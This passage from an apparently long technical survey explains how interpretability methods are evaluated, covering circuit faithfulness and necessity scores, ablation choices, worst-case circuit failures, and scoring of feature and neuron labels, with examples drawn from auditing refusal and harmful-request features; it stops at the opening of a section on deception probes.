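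Edin and colleagues object to CMD because it can penalize a method for finding suppressing components. A strong negative component has a large absolute score, so it enters the circuit early, lowers faithfulness and raises CMD. Whether this happens depends on the sizes of the effects. The next table compares a method that scores every component correctly with one that scores the suppressing component 0. It uses a plain average over circuit sizes instead of the integral.

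| True contributions | Method | Order of entry | f at each size | Average distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6, +3, −4 | Correct | +6, −4, +3 | 1.2, 0.4, 1.0 | 0.27 |
| +6, +3, −4 | Misses the −4 | +6, +3, −4 | 1.2, 1.8, 1.0 | 0.33 |
| +3, +3, +3, −4 | Correct | −4, +3, +3, +3 | −0.8, −0.2, 0.4, 1.0 | 0.90 |
| +3, +3, +3, −4 | Misses the −4 | +3, +3, +3, −4 | 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 1.0 | 0.35 |

The correct method scores better in the first model, but the objection holds in the second, where the correct method does much worse because the suppressing component ranks above every helpful one. On the benchmark the penalty is often small because it most affects small circuits, which have little weight. The ranking methods that Arad and colleagues tested with replacement values from other prompts all had a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03 on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, which leaves almost no room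 for a penalty or for telling the methods apart.

Arad and colleagues, whose group overlaps with the benchmark's authors, keep both measures because they serve different purposes. CPR suits a search for components that make the model do a task well, while CMD suits an attempt to explain everything the model does to produce a behaviour, even an unwanted one. Someone studying unsafe outputs usually needs CMD, but it doesn't distinguish the signs of effects, so a good value doesn't show which components promote the unsafe output and which suppress it. Finding that out requires a separate comparison of predicted and measured effects.

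### A cap and a test of necessity

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a different summary, the circuit recognition score. It caps faithfulness at 1 for each circuit size, then averages over sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight. With the benchmark's ten sizes, circuits with 1% or less of the components get about 39% of the weight instead of 1.4%.

This can change which method scores better. On a test of subject-verb agreement in the model Qwen3-1.7B, one method's circuits recovered the behaviour from the smallest sizes onwards, while the other method's circuits recovered nothing until they included about 1% of the components, and then overshot.

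| Summary (higher is better) | Early recovery | Late recovery with overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Circuit recognition score | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The cap removes the reward for overshooting, but the circuit still lacks the suppressing component. Evaluators who use the cap should therefore also report how far the uncapped curve rises above 1.

A circuit with high faithfulness can support the behaviour on its own, but this doesn't show that the model depends on it. Suppose either of two heads, A and B, is enough to give a logit difference of 4, and having both adds nothing. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} then all have a faithfulness of 1. If the behaviour is unsafe, a developer who trusts the circuit {A} and disables A won't stop the behaviour, because B still produces it.

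A test of necessity catches this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. Their score, "kill", is the resulting drop in the average logit difference divided by the drop from ablating every candidate component. In the example with A and B, kill is 0 for {A} and {B} separately and 1 for {A, B}.

GPT-2 small contains backups of this kind. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the main group of heads that write "Mary", the logit difference fell by only 0.14. Patching the backup heads lowered it by 0.74, so the backups seemed more important. But the main group had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60, when the test also held some later components at their original values so that they couldn't compensate.

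Compensation also happens inside single attention heads. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so lowering one weight raises the others. Edin and colleagues give an example in which a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions that carry the values 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two positions moves its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1 unless both are removed. They found between 65 and 1,200 such cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. A method that tests one item at a time can miss both positions, and a circuit built from its ranking will then lack something the model uses.

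Necessity adds no information beyond faithfulness, however, when effects are additive. In the model with contributions of +6, +3 and −4, ablating {+6, +3} lowers the total from 5 to −4, so kill is 9/5 = 1.8, the same as faithfulness. The two measures are also equal for each of the other two circuits. So kill can expose a missing backup, but when capped at 1, it can't expose a missing suppressing component.

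The published results suggest that leaving suppressing heads until last even helps. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by their estimated effects, once from most positive to most negative and once by absolute size. The table gives average recognition scores over 15 combinations of model and task. "Net" is kill minus the average damage to other tasks.

| Source of the estimated effects | Ranking | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
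|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each head | Signed | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Patching each head | Absolute | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Gradients | Signed | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Gradients | Absolute | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Gradients averaged along a path | Signed | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Gradients averaged along a path | Absolute | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

The signed ranking does better in every comparison, probably because the absolute ranking puts heads like 10.7 near the top, where they lower the score. These measures are useful for finding a small set of heads that drives a behaviour, but they don't reliably show whether the explanation includes every component that suppresses it. To check that, an evaluator needs a separate list of negative effects.

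The net score accounts for damage to other tasks, because breaking a general-purpose component damages every task. On Qwen3-1.7B, one gradient method matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three, meaning that disabling those circuits damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the intended one. This matters to anyone who wants to remove an unsafe behaviour without ruining the model. Net counts an improvement on another task as zero damage, so if removing the circuit also made the model better at something dangerous, the score wouldn't show it.

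These additions take little compute once a circuit is finished. Kill needs one more run per prompt and circuit size, with the opposite set of components ablated, and net repeats that run for every comparison task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) goes further, with statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it contains anything superfluous. Of six published circuits, those that researchers had built into a model by hand met the ideal, while those discovered in trained models met the three requirements to varying degrees.

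### The choice of ablation

A faithfulness score also depends on how the evaluator ablates the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues list six choices, including the size of the components, the value that replaces an activation, and whether the ablation covers every token or only some. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made all the same choices.

They then changed the choices one at a time for the Mary-and-John circuit, whose published score was 87%.

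| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate single connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from one other prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token instead of the tokens the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Put "John" before "Mary" at the start of the sentence | Higher |
| Average over more prompts to get the replacement value | Higher |

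*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* reports a median score well over 100% for ablating connections at the specified tokens, the method closest to the circuit's definition. Its blog version says that averaging over about four prompts is enough to reproduce the published 87%. That score therefore depends partly on the number of prompts in the reference set, which has nothing to do with the heads.

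Some of these differences arise because evaluators are asking different questions. Replacing a component's output with zeros removes even the information that all the test sentences share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name, so it suits an evaluator who wants to know what makes the model output a name at all. Replacing it with an average over similar sentences keeps that information, so it suits an evaluator who wants to know what makes the model output one name rather than the other.

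Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on tiny models compiled from known programs, so the true mechanism was certain. One model computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input leaves that information intact, so the connection looks unnecessary, but setting the activation to zero breaks the model. Earlier work had used zeros to define the correct circuit but had tested search methods that use activations from another input, so the methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues also used activations from another input to define the correct circuit, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

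The replacement value can also hide a sign error. In the competition, this value comes from a paired prompt that pushes the model towards the opposite answer. Let m be the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's, and suppose it is 3 for the full model, m(N), and −3 for the fully ablated model, m(∅). A circuit with m(C) = −1 gives the wrong answer but still has a positive faithfulness of (−1 + 3)/(3 + 3), or 0.33. A circuit that scores both answers equally gets 0.5. Evaluators should publish m(N), m(∅) and m(C) alongside the ratio, so that readers can see which answer the circuit favours.

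For unsafe behaviour, the choice of ablation determines which parts of the mechanism the circuit includes. If every reference prompt is also a harmful request, the components that detect harm will have similar activations on all the prompts, so replacing those activations will change little. The resulting circuit could explain how the model words a refusal but not what makes it refuse.

### Worst cases

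In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the prompts on which a circuit's output differs most from the model's. They compared the probabilities that the circuit and the model give to every possible next word, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Errors on different prompts therefore can't cancel.

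They tested the Mary-and-John circuit and two others. One of these completes the documentation of a Python function with the name of the next parameter. The other completes sentences about how long something lasted, where the end year has to be later than the start year. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 sources of replacement activations, which gave a million pairs.

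| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even the mean divergence for the Mary-and-John circuit, 5.15 (in natural logarithms), is large. If the model were certain of one word, the circuit would give that word a probability of about 0.6%. Part of the gap comes from the test's design, because the replacement activations could come from a sentence about a different object and place, whereas the 87% was based on closely matched sentences and the logits of just two names.

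The worst cases are more informative than the maximum itself. For the Mary-and-John circuit, many of them involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. For the Python circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs took their replacement activations from the same function, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the original prompt didn't contain it. For the years circuit, the worst cases had very few valid answers, such as years after 94, but in all ten the circuit's top answer still matched the model's.

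This kind of structured failure matters more for unsafe behaviour than for names. A circuit could match the model on nearly all requests but fail on one rare topic because a component outside the circuit controls the behaviour on that topic. An auditor who relied on the circuit would miss the topic, and an attacker could look for it.

Testing for rare failures takes many prompts. By the formula of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, an evaluator needs 1,049 independent samples for a reasonably tight upper bound on the 99th percentile that holds with 95% confidence. A bound on the 99.9th percentile at 99.9% confidence takes 31,236. These bounds cover only the kinds of prompt in the sample, and the Mary-and-John sentences in their study used just eight objects. If a trigger appears in 1 of 10,000 prompts, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing it. Writing prompts for each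 suspected trigger and scoring them separately is better.

The divergence also has no sign. It is high both when a circuit is too confident in the model's answer and when the circuit prefers a different answer, so an evaluator still has to read the outputs for the worst prompts.

### The model's mistakes

A circuit that explains a model should reproduce the model's mistakes. Average faithfulness hardly tests this, because benchmarks favour tasks that models do well. The competition included only combinations of model and task with an accuracy of at least 75%. Some evaluations remove mistakes altogether. Edin and colleagues, for example, tested input ratings only on examples that all their models had answered correctly.

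A circuit can correct a model's mistake and still get a perfect score. Suppose a model has a logit difference of +4 on nine prompts and −2 on a tenth, which it gets wrong. The circuit has +3.5 on the first nine and +2.5 on the tenth. Both totals are 34, so if an empty circuit has a logit difference of 0 on every prompt, faithfulness is exactly 1. On the tenth prompt alone, it is 2.5/(−2), or −1.25.

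Counting how often the circuit and the model give the same answer has a similar weakness. On the ordinary Mary-and-John sentences, a circuit that always ranked the correct name above the other one would match GPT-2 small's answer 99.3% of the time but reproduce none of its errors.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* scores right and wrong answers separately, which exposes failures that a combined score can hide. In an invented example with 1,000 prompts, a circuit looks good until the evaluator splits the results this way.

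| Model's answer | Prompts | Circuit gives the same answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 900 | 100% |
| Wrong | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

When a question has more than two possible answers, a circuit reproduces the model's mistake only if it gives the same wrong answer. With four options, a circuit that picks a wrong option at random will match the model's a third of the time, so the evaluator should compare the agreement with that baseline.

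In safety work, the model's mistakes are often what needs explaining. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and a developer wants to know why it complies with the other 2%. A circuit that always refused would match the model's behavior on 98% of these requests but explain none of the failures. It could also mislead the developer, who might conclude that the failures were noise because they disappear when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

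The main difficulty is finding enough mistakes. At an error rate of 0.7%, an evaluator needs about 14,300 ordinary Mary-and-John sentences to collect 100 errors. The model gets 23.4% of Wang and colleagues' harder sentences wrong, which mention "Mary" twice, so about 430 of those would be enough. But they differ from the sentences used to find the circuit, so the circuit could disagree with the model because of the new wording rather than the mistakes. The evaluator should therefore also measure agreement on the harder sentences that the model gets right. If agreement is high on those and low on the errors, the circuit is missing whatever causes the errors.

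## Scoring the label of a feature

Each part of a circuit responds to something, and a feature's label, such as "instructions for making weapons", describes what that feature responds to. Evaluators score a label by testing how well it predicts when the feature is active on new text. The usual scores drop sharply when a label names the wrong subject, but several of them hardly change when it reverses the order of strong and weak activation or covers far more than the feature does.

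### From activations to a score

The standard procedure comes from OpenAI's 2023 work on single neurons, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes it in detail. An evaluator runs the model over a large body of text and picks the five 64-token excerpts where the feature activates most strongly. The evaluator then sets negative activations to 0 and converts positive ones to whole numbers up to 10. A language model called the explainer reads the excerpts with these numbers and writes a label. A second language model, the scorer, receives the label and some new text, but not the activations.

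In simulation, the scorer predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions p and the true activations a:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

The bars stand for averages over all tokens, and r ranges from −1 to 1. In the other two tests, the scorer only answers yes or no. In detection, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) define it in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, the scorer decides whether any token in an excerpt activates the feature. In fuzzing, the scorer decides whether the marked tokens in an excerpt activate it. Evaluators compute an accuracy or an AUROC from the answers.

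Detection and fuzzing became popular because they are fast and cheap. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports a running time of 4.29 seconds for five examples, compared with 73.9 seconds for simulation. Labelling and scoring 1.5 million features cost about $1,300 with the cheaper system and would have cost about $200,000 with earlier methods.

The yes-or-no tests also discard information about how strongly a feature activates. Suppose a feature's activation is 9 on one token, 4 on another and 0 on the remaining 98. A label that leads the scorer to predict these values gets r = 1. If the label swaps the two active tokens and the scorer predicts 4 and 9, r is 0.74. If the label leaves out strength and the scorer predicts 5 for both, r is 0.93. All three labels get a perfect score in a yes-or-no test.

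So a swap does lower the simulation score, but the 98 zeros are easy to predict and keep the score at a level many readers would call good. A complete reversal is much easier to see, because a label that describes the feature as active everywhere except on those two tokens gets r = −0.93.

OpenAI's method can rescale the predictions with a fitted straight line before computing the score, which could hide even a negative correlation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* points out that rescaling leaves the correlation unchanged if the line's slope is positive. If the slope is negative, rescaling reverses the correlation's sign, so −0.93 becomes +0.93. An evaluator who rescales should therefore check the slope for every feature.

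This table lists what each test can register in principle, assuming a scorer that makes no mistakes.

| Error in the label | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong subject | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Right excerpt, wrong token | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Strong and moderate activation swapped | Falls somewhat | No change | No change |
| Too broad | Falls if the test includes near misses | Same | Same |
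| Wrong party (the user's text or the model's reply) | Falls if the test includes both | Same | Same |
| Wrong effect on the model's output | No change | No change | No change |

The conditions in the table are often not met in practice. Test excerpts usually come from ordinary web text, which contains no conversations between a user and a model, so a label can name the wrong party and still get full marks. None of the three tests measures how the feature affects the output. Measuring that requires a separate experiment that changes the feature.

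### Swapping strong and moderate activation

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* has the cleanest test of a direction error in labels. It uses 80 artificial features and compares a correct label with one that swaps the strongly and moderately active scenes. Word choice sets the activation strength for 40 of the features, and context sets it for the other 40.

Five scoring rules scored both labels on 18 new sets of three scenes per feature (strong, moderate and silent). The order of the scenes was balanced so that position carried no information. A rule succeeded on a feature if it gave the correct label a higher score than the reversed one. Scores were compared only within each rule because the rules use different scales.

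Many features ended in a tie, so the results come in two forms. The strict count includes only features whose correct label scored higher. The second measure also gives half a point for each tie, so a rule that always tied would get 0.50.

| Scoring rule | Correct label strictly higher, out of 80 | Share, with ties as half |
|---|---|---|
| DAME (ranks three excerpts) | 80 | 1.00 |
| Strength sorted into bins | 67 | 0.88 |
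| On/off detection | At most 22 | 0.58 |
| On/off, in the style of the AutoInterp benchmark | At most 22 | 0.31 |
| Fuzzing style | At most 22 | 0.24 |

In the second column of results, the on/off rules fail in different ways. Detection's share of 0.58 is worth 46.5 points, and with at most 22 wins it must have tied on at least 49 of the 80 features. The fuzzing-style rule got only 19.5 points, which is worse than choosing between the two labels at random. To score that low, it must have given the reversed label the higher score for at least 41 features. The pattern of active and inactive scenes cannot favour either label, so this preference presumably comes from how the scorer reacted to the wording.

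Sorting activations into bins by strength did much better, but it has a weakness that artificial features may not expose. The bins run from 0 to the feature's highest activation. If one outlier token reaches 100, activations of 8 and 4 both fall in the lowest of ten bins, so swapping them does not change the score.

DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation) avoids fixed bins. The evaluator sorts a feature's excerpts by activation and reserves the strongest 20 for writing the label. Each test question contains three excerpts, one each from the high, middle and low groups, with their activations hidden. The scorer uses the label to rank the three by activation. A feature's score is the share of 20 questions with exactly the right order, and guessing gives 1 in 6.

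The score is strict because it requires the exact order. If a label makes the scorer swap the top two excerpts in every question, the exact score is 0, well below guessing. But two of the three pairs are still in the right order, so a score based on pairs would be 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A rank correlation would be 0.50, where guessing averages 0. DAME's software also records these more lenient measures, so a reader should check which one a paper reports.

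The perfect result also depends on labels that state the order. Real labels in the study had a target length of 15 words, which seldom leaves room for the order, so the scorer has to infer strength from how well each excerpt fits the label. On real features, the average exact score was between 60% and 65%. DAME also takes most of its excerpts from text that activates the feature, so it is a weak test of labels that are too broad.

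A swapped label could mislead an audit even if the auditor never sets a threshold. Suppose a feature's activation is about 9 on instructions for making weapons and about 4 on news reports about weapons, but its label reverses the two. After a model update, average activation on weapons-related messages rises from 4 to 9. The auditor concludes that users have moved from asking for instructions to discussing the news, when the opposite has happened.

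Having people inspect the labels more closely won't necessarily help if they aren't looking for order. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that a single score mixes different kinds of failure. They built a tool that lets researchers sort features into five categories: features that are well explained, features whose label misses a shared spelling pattern, features whose label misses a shared context, features that split one concept arbitrarily, and features with no coherent pattern. Researchers would probably put a feature with a swapped label in the well-explained category, because the label captures what the active excerpts have in common.

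### The most heavily used features

The "dominance" in DAME's name is a feature's average share of the total activation on a token. If three features have activations of 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. A wrong label on the first feature distorts a larger part of any explanation that uses these features, but an ordinary average over features weights them all equally.

Across more than 600 sparse autoencoders, the quarter of features with the largest shares averaged 61.8% on the exact ranking, compared with 64.1% for the rest, and did worse in 65.2% of the autoencoders. This difference can disappear with an on/off score. On two autoencoders chosen for their large gap, the top quarter scored 11.83 and 9.50 percentage points lower with DAME, but 0.13 and 0.35 points higher with an on/off score.

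The gap is real but small on average, and its size depends on the test. It remained when the labels had up to 60 words and when each top feature was compared with a feature that is active about equally often. With different combinations of explainer and scorer on six autoencoders, it ranged from 3.25 to 18.84 points. It was absent in two of the seven types of autoencoder. Results for larger models were mixed. The top quarter did worse in 75% of the autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B, but in only 41.7% to 50% of those for three sizes of Qwen3, which is no more than expected by chance. An auditor should therefore score the most heavily used features separately instead of assuming that their labels are worse.

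DAME takes more computation than a yes-or-no test, but not a prohibitive amount. The whole evaluation, including several simpler measures, took 150 to 200 GPU hours, mostly for writing and scoring labels.

### Earning a score without the label

A high score is evidence for a label only if nobody could get it without reading the label. An explanation-free baseline checks this by applying a simple rule that ignores the label to the same test items. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* built several such rules for scores on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels.

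A typical fuzzing run on the site has 20 excerpts on which the feature is active and five on which it is silent. In an active excerpt, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the excerpt's maximum. In a silent excerpt, it marks random tokens, as many as the average number of active tokens per active excerpt, rounded up. That average includes active tokens below the 0.3 threshold, which the software doesn't mark in active excerpts. As a result, silent excerpts have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

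The baseline rule is given n, rejects any excerpt with exactly n marks and accepts all others. Its score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active excerpts it accepts and the share of silent ones it rejects. In the run for one GPT-2 feature, every silent excerpt had two marks and every active one had one, so the rule got all 25 right. Over 1,001 runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the labels.

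The rule gets some help from n, which comes from the activations. A second rule did not use n and answered yes whenever an excerpt had fewer marks than the most heavily marked excerpt in its run. It scored 0.905, and in a test with a plan fixed in advance it scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for Gemma-2-2B, the rule scored 0.837 and the language models 0.794, but this is too few runs to establish a difference.

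The evidence suggests that the language models didn't count marks. They accepted active excerpts with n marks about as often as other active excerpts. When the marks in silent excerpts followed the same pattern as those in active ones, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is no better than guessing. The score of llama-3.1-70b, one of the models behind the stored results, changed by only 0.001. So 0.838 may well reflect the labels, but the score alone cannot establish that, because a rule that ignores the labels scores higher.

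Simulation on these excerpts has a similar flaw. The software cuts most excerpts to 17 tokens around the peak, so 91.3% of the active excerpts peak at the middle token. The study ran simulation for 49 features with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev's average correlation with the real labels was 0.478, while a rule that predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for the others reached about 0.72.

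The remedy is to cut excerpts at random positions. The middle-token rule then scored 0.003, while Jev scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels from other features. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* proposes this pattern as the standard, so a scorer should beat the best explanation-free rule with the real label and fail to beat it with a shuffled one. The check adds little work, because the rules need no language model and the shuffled labels need only one more run. It doesn't test direction, though, because a label that names the right subject but reverses the direction would still beat a shuffled one.

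### Credit between texts and within texts

A correlation over many excerpts mixes two skills, picking the right excerpts and picking the right tokens within them. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* separates these with a standard identity:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

The first term is the credit earned within excerpts, where r_w is the correlation between the activations and the predictions after subtracting each excerpt's average from both. The second term is the credit earned between excerpts, where r_b is the correlation between the excerpt averages of the activations and those of the predictions. η² is the share of the variation in true activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

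Suppose a feature's activations are 8 and 6 on the two tokens of one excerpt, and 0 and 0 on the two tokens of another. The average is 3.5, and the squared deviations from it add up to 51. Differences between the excerpts account for 49 of this, so η² is 49/51, or 0.96.

| Label | Predictions | Within excerpts | Between excerpts | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8, 6 and 0, 0 | +0.04 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
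| Order reversed | 6, 8 and 0, 0 | −0.04 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| No order | 7, 7 and 0, 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The label with the reversed order scores 0.92, because almost all the credit comes from knowing which excerpt is active. r_w is +1 for the correct label and −1 for the reversed one, which makes the error obvious. An evaluator who already has the predictions can compute r_w with almost no extra work. r_w only measures order within an excerpt, so it would miss a label that swaps two whole excerpts.

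This problem also occurs in real data. OpenAI's test sets mix excerpts with very high activation and random ones. On 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.160. Predicting each excerpt's true average activation for all of its tokens would give 0.288, without any knowledge of which tokens are active. Jev scored 0.197 on the same neurons, but 0.027 of its 0.037 gain over GPT-4 came from differences between excerpts and only 0.010 from differences within them.

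These findings weaken claims based on the level of a score, such as "our labels are 84% accurate". They don't show that published rankings of features or autoencoders are wrong. Jev's ranking of 49 features on the centred excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.732 with its ranking on the randomly cut excerpts, and 0.512 with the ranking from the middle-token rule. One pair of autoencoders had a published difference of 0.03 in fuzzing score, and removing the clues in the marks changed that difference by 0.004.

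That is weak reassurance, because the ranking test could have missed a real problem. When the study planted a middle-token clue in half of 43 features, the test detected no problem in any of 200 tries. Published rankings therefore remain open to doubt, but no error in them has been demonstrated.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Test excerpts also determine whether a score can catch a label that is too broad or too narrow. Correlation was one of five scores that passed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests for this, but only when they computed it on all the data. It failed on the mixture of top and random excerpts that OpenAI's method uses to save money. AUROC also failed, and van der Ben and colleagues use it for detection and fuzzing.

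Some evaluators show human raters only the inputs with the highest activation and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that this is the same as measuring recall, so it also fails to detect when a label is too broad.

Random silent excerpts often fail to expose an overly broad label, because near misses are rare. Suppose a feature is active only on instructions for making weapons, but its label is "weapons". If 1 excerpt in 1,000 mentions weapons without giving instructions, a test with five random silent excerpts has a 0.5% chance of including one. With 100 silent excerpts, the chance is still under 10%. Evaluators need to deliberately collect or write such excerpts, such as news reports, history and fiction about weapons.

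A label can also be too narrow without getting a lower score. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but is active on only about 0.01% of tokens. If the strongest excerpts are all about Socrates, the label will probably be "Socrates". A random sample may contain neither subject, in which case predicting that the feature is never active is always correct.

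Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested breadth without using a label. They gave a language model 15 excerpts on which a feature was active and asked it for ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. Of 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less.

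To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, people compared some of the failures with the original excerpts without knowing the source of each text. They rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real excerpts, so the imitations were good. About 6% of the well-scored features therefore fail to activate on at least half of the text that seems to fit them. The share could be different among all features, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that often stopped activating when their own excerpts were shortened. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled.

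Low sensitivity matters most when an auditor takes a feature's inactivity as evidence that nothing is wrong. Tian and colleagues use the example of a feature that seems to respond to harmful requests. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.2. If its failures are independent, the probability that it activates on none of ten harmful requests is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In that case, an auditor who trusted the label "harmful requests" would conclude that none of the ten was harmful.

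The failures may not be independent. In feature absorption, a general feature is inactive whenever a more specific one activates in its place, as when a feature for mathematics is inactive on algebra. A feature for harmful requests could likewise be inactive on every request about poisons because another feature activates on those instead. A larger sample of ordinary harmful requests wouldn't reveal this, so the auditor would have to test each kind of harm separately.

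### What else changes a score

Before blaming a label for a low score, an evaluator has to know how much the score varies for other reasons. Van der Ben and colleagues changed the source of the text, the random sample of excerpts, the explainer and the wording of the label, one at a time, and measured what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A share of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and a share near 0 means that the scores reflect almost no lasting differences between features. These are the results for Pythia-160M.

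| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Sample of excerpts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

When simulation scoring was repeated on a new sample from the same text, the features came out in an essentially new order. The sample accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. Average scores hide such changes in ranking. The mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text, even though the ten best features on one source could be quite different from the ten best on another. Some of these differences are legitimate, since a feature for computer code should score badly on Wikipedia. But the rankings also differed between two collections of general web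 text.

The correct label and the one with a planted error therefore need to be tested on the same excerpts with the same scorer. Otherwise, chance differences between samples could outweigh the effect of the swap. The comparison with a harmless paraphrase is especially important for fuzzing, because its values in the last row are low.

A good label score also doesn't show that the feature reflects anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random parameters. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those for trained models. This is probably because even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a feature that responds to one word is easy to label accurately. An accurate label for such a feature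 is therefore not evidence that the model uses the related concept. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random models, and measures of how abstract a feature is.

### Positive and negative activations of one neuron

The activations of sparse autoencoder features are usually zero or positive, but neuron activations in many language models can also be strongly negative. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the model's running total. An activation of −5 therefore pushes the total in the opposite direction to an activation of +5.

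Researchers have recently regained interest in neurons as an alternative to sparse autoencoder features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers can understand most neurons directly and had misread the evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in them. He counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units, or poles, and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job.

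The claim is disputed, but the published objection concerns the number of neurons involved, not the quality of their labels. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest model in the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each pole has a clear label, a person might have to read a great many labels to follow one prediction.

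If the two poles have different functions, a label built from positive peaks describes only one of them. OpenAI's procedure always omits the negative pole, because it sets negative activations to 0 before passing them to the explainer. Suppose a neuron's activation is +6 on instructions for making weapons, 0 on recipes and −5 on fiction, and its label is "weapon instructions". From this label, the scorer predicts 6, 0 and 0. If the evaluator also sets negative values to 0 in the test, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is 1. If the evaluator keeps the true values, the correlation is still 0.89, although the label leaves out the neuron's second-strongest response.

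Now suppose the neuron's fixed vector makes the model more likely to refuse. The neuron then helps the model refuse requests for weapon instructions, but it also makes refusal less likely on fiction, which could help explain why the model answers a dangerous request when a user presents it as a story. The label is correct but covers only the weapon requests, so an auditor who reads it will think the neuron does nothing otherwise and would never look at it when investigating that failure.

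Even among activations of the same sign, the strongest can give an incomplete picture of a feature. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng found that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's effect on the model. Inputs with lower activations were often very different from the strongest examples and couldn't be reliably predicted from them. Paulo and Belrose found that moderate and weak activations also carry meaning, but less clearly. In their test, people saw four excerpts that activate a feature about equally strongly and one that doesn't activate it, and had to find the odd one out. They succeeded 78% of the time when the four came from the strongest activations and 65% of the time overall, compared with 20% for guessing.

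These gaps matter when auditors pick neurons by their descriptions. Shone and Dunlap did this to detect harmful text, and their neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An evaluator can close the largest gap by writing separate labels for the positive and negative poles, each based on excerpts from that pole's full range of strength. Each label then needs its own score, on excerpts that include the other pole, so that a label that confuses the two scores lower. This roughly doubles the work of labelling.

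## Scoring a probe: reversed readings and missed deception

A probe makes its predictions without a written label, but people still give its output a name, such as "truth" or "deception", and act on that name. The usual scores measure how well the output separates two groups of examples, but they don't always show which group has the named property, or whether the groups differ in that property.

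### Training a linear probe

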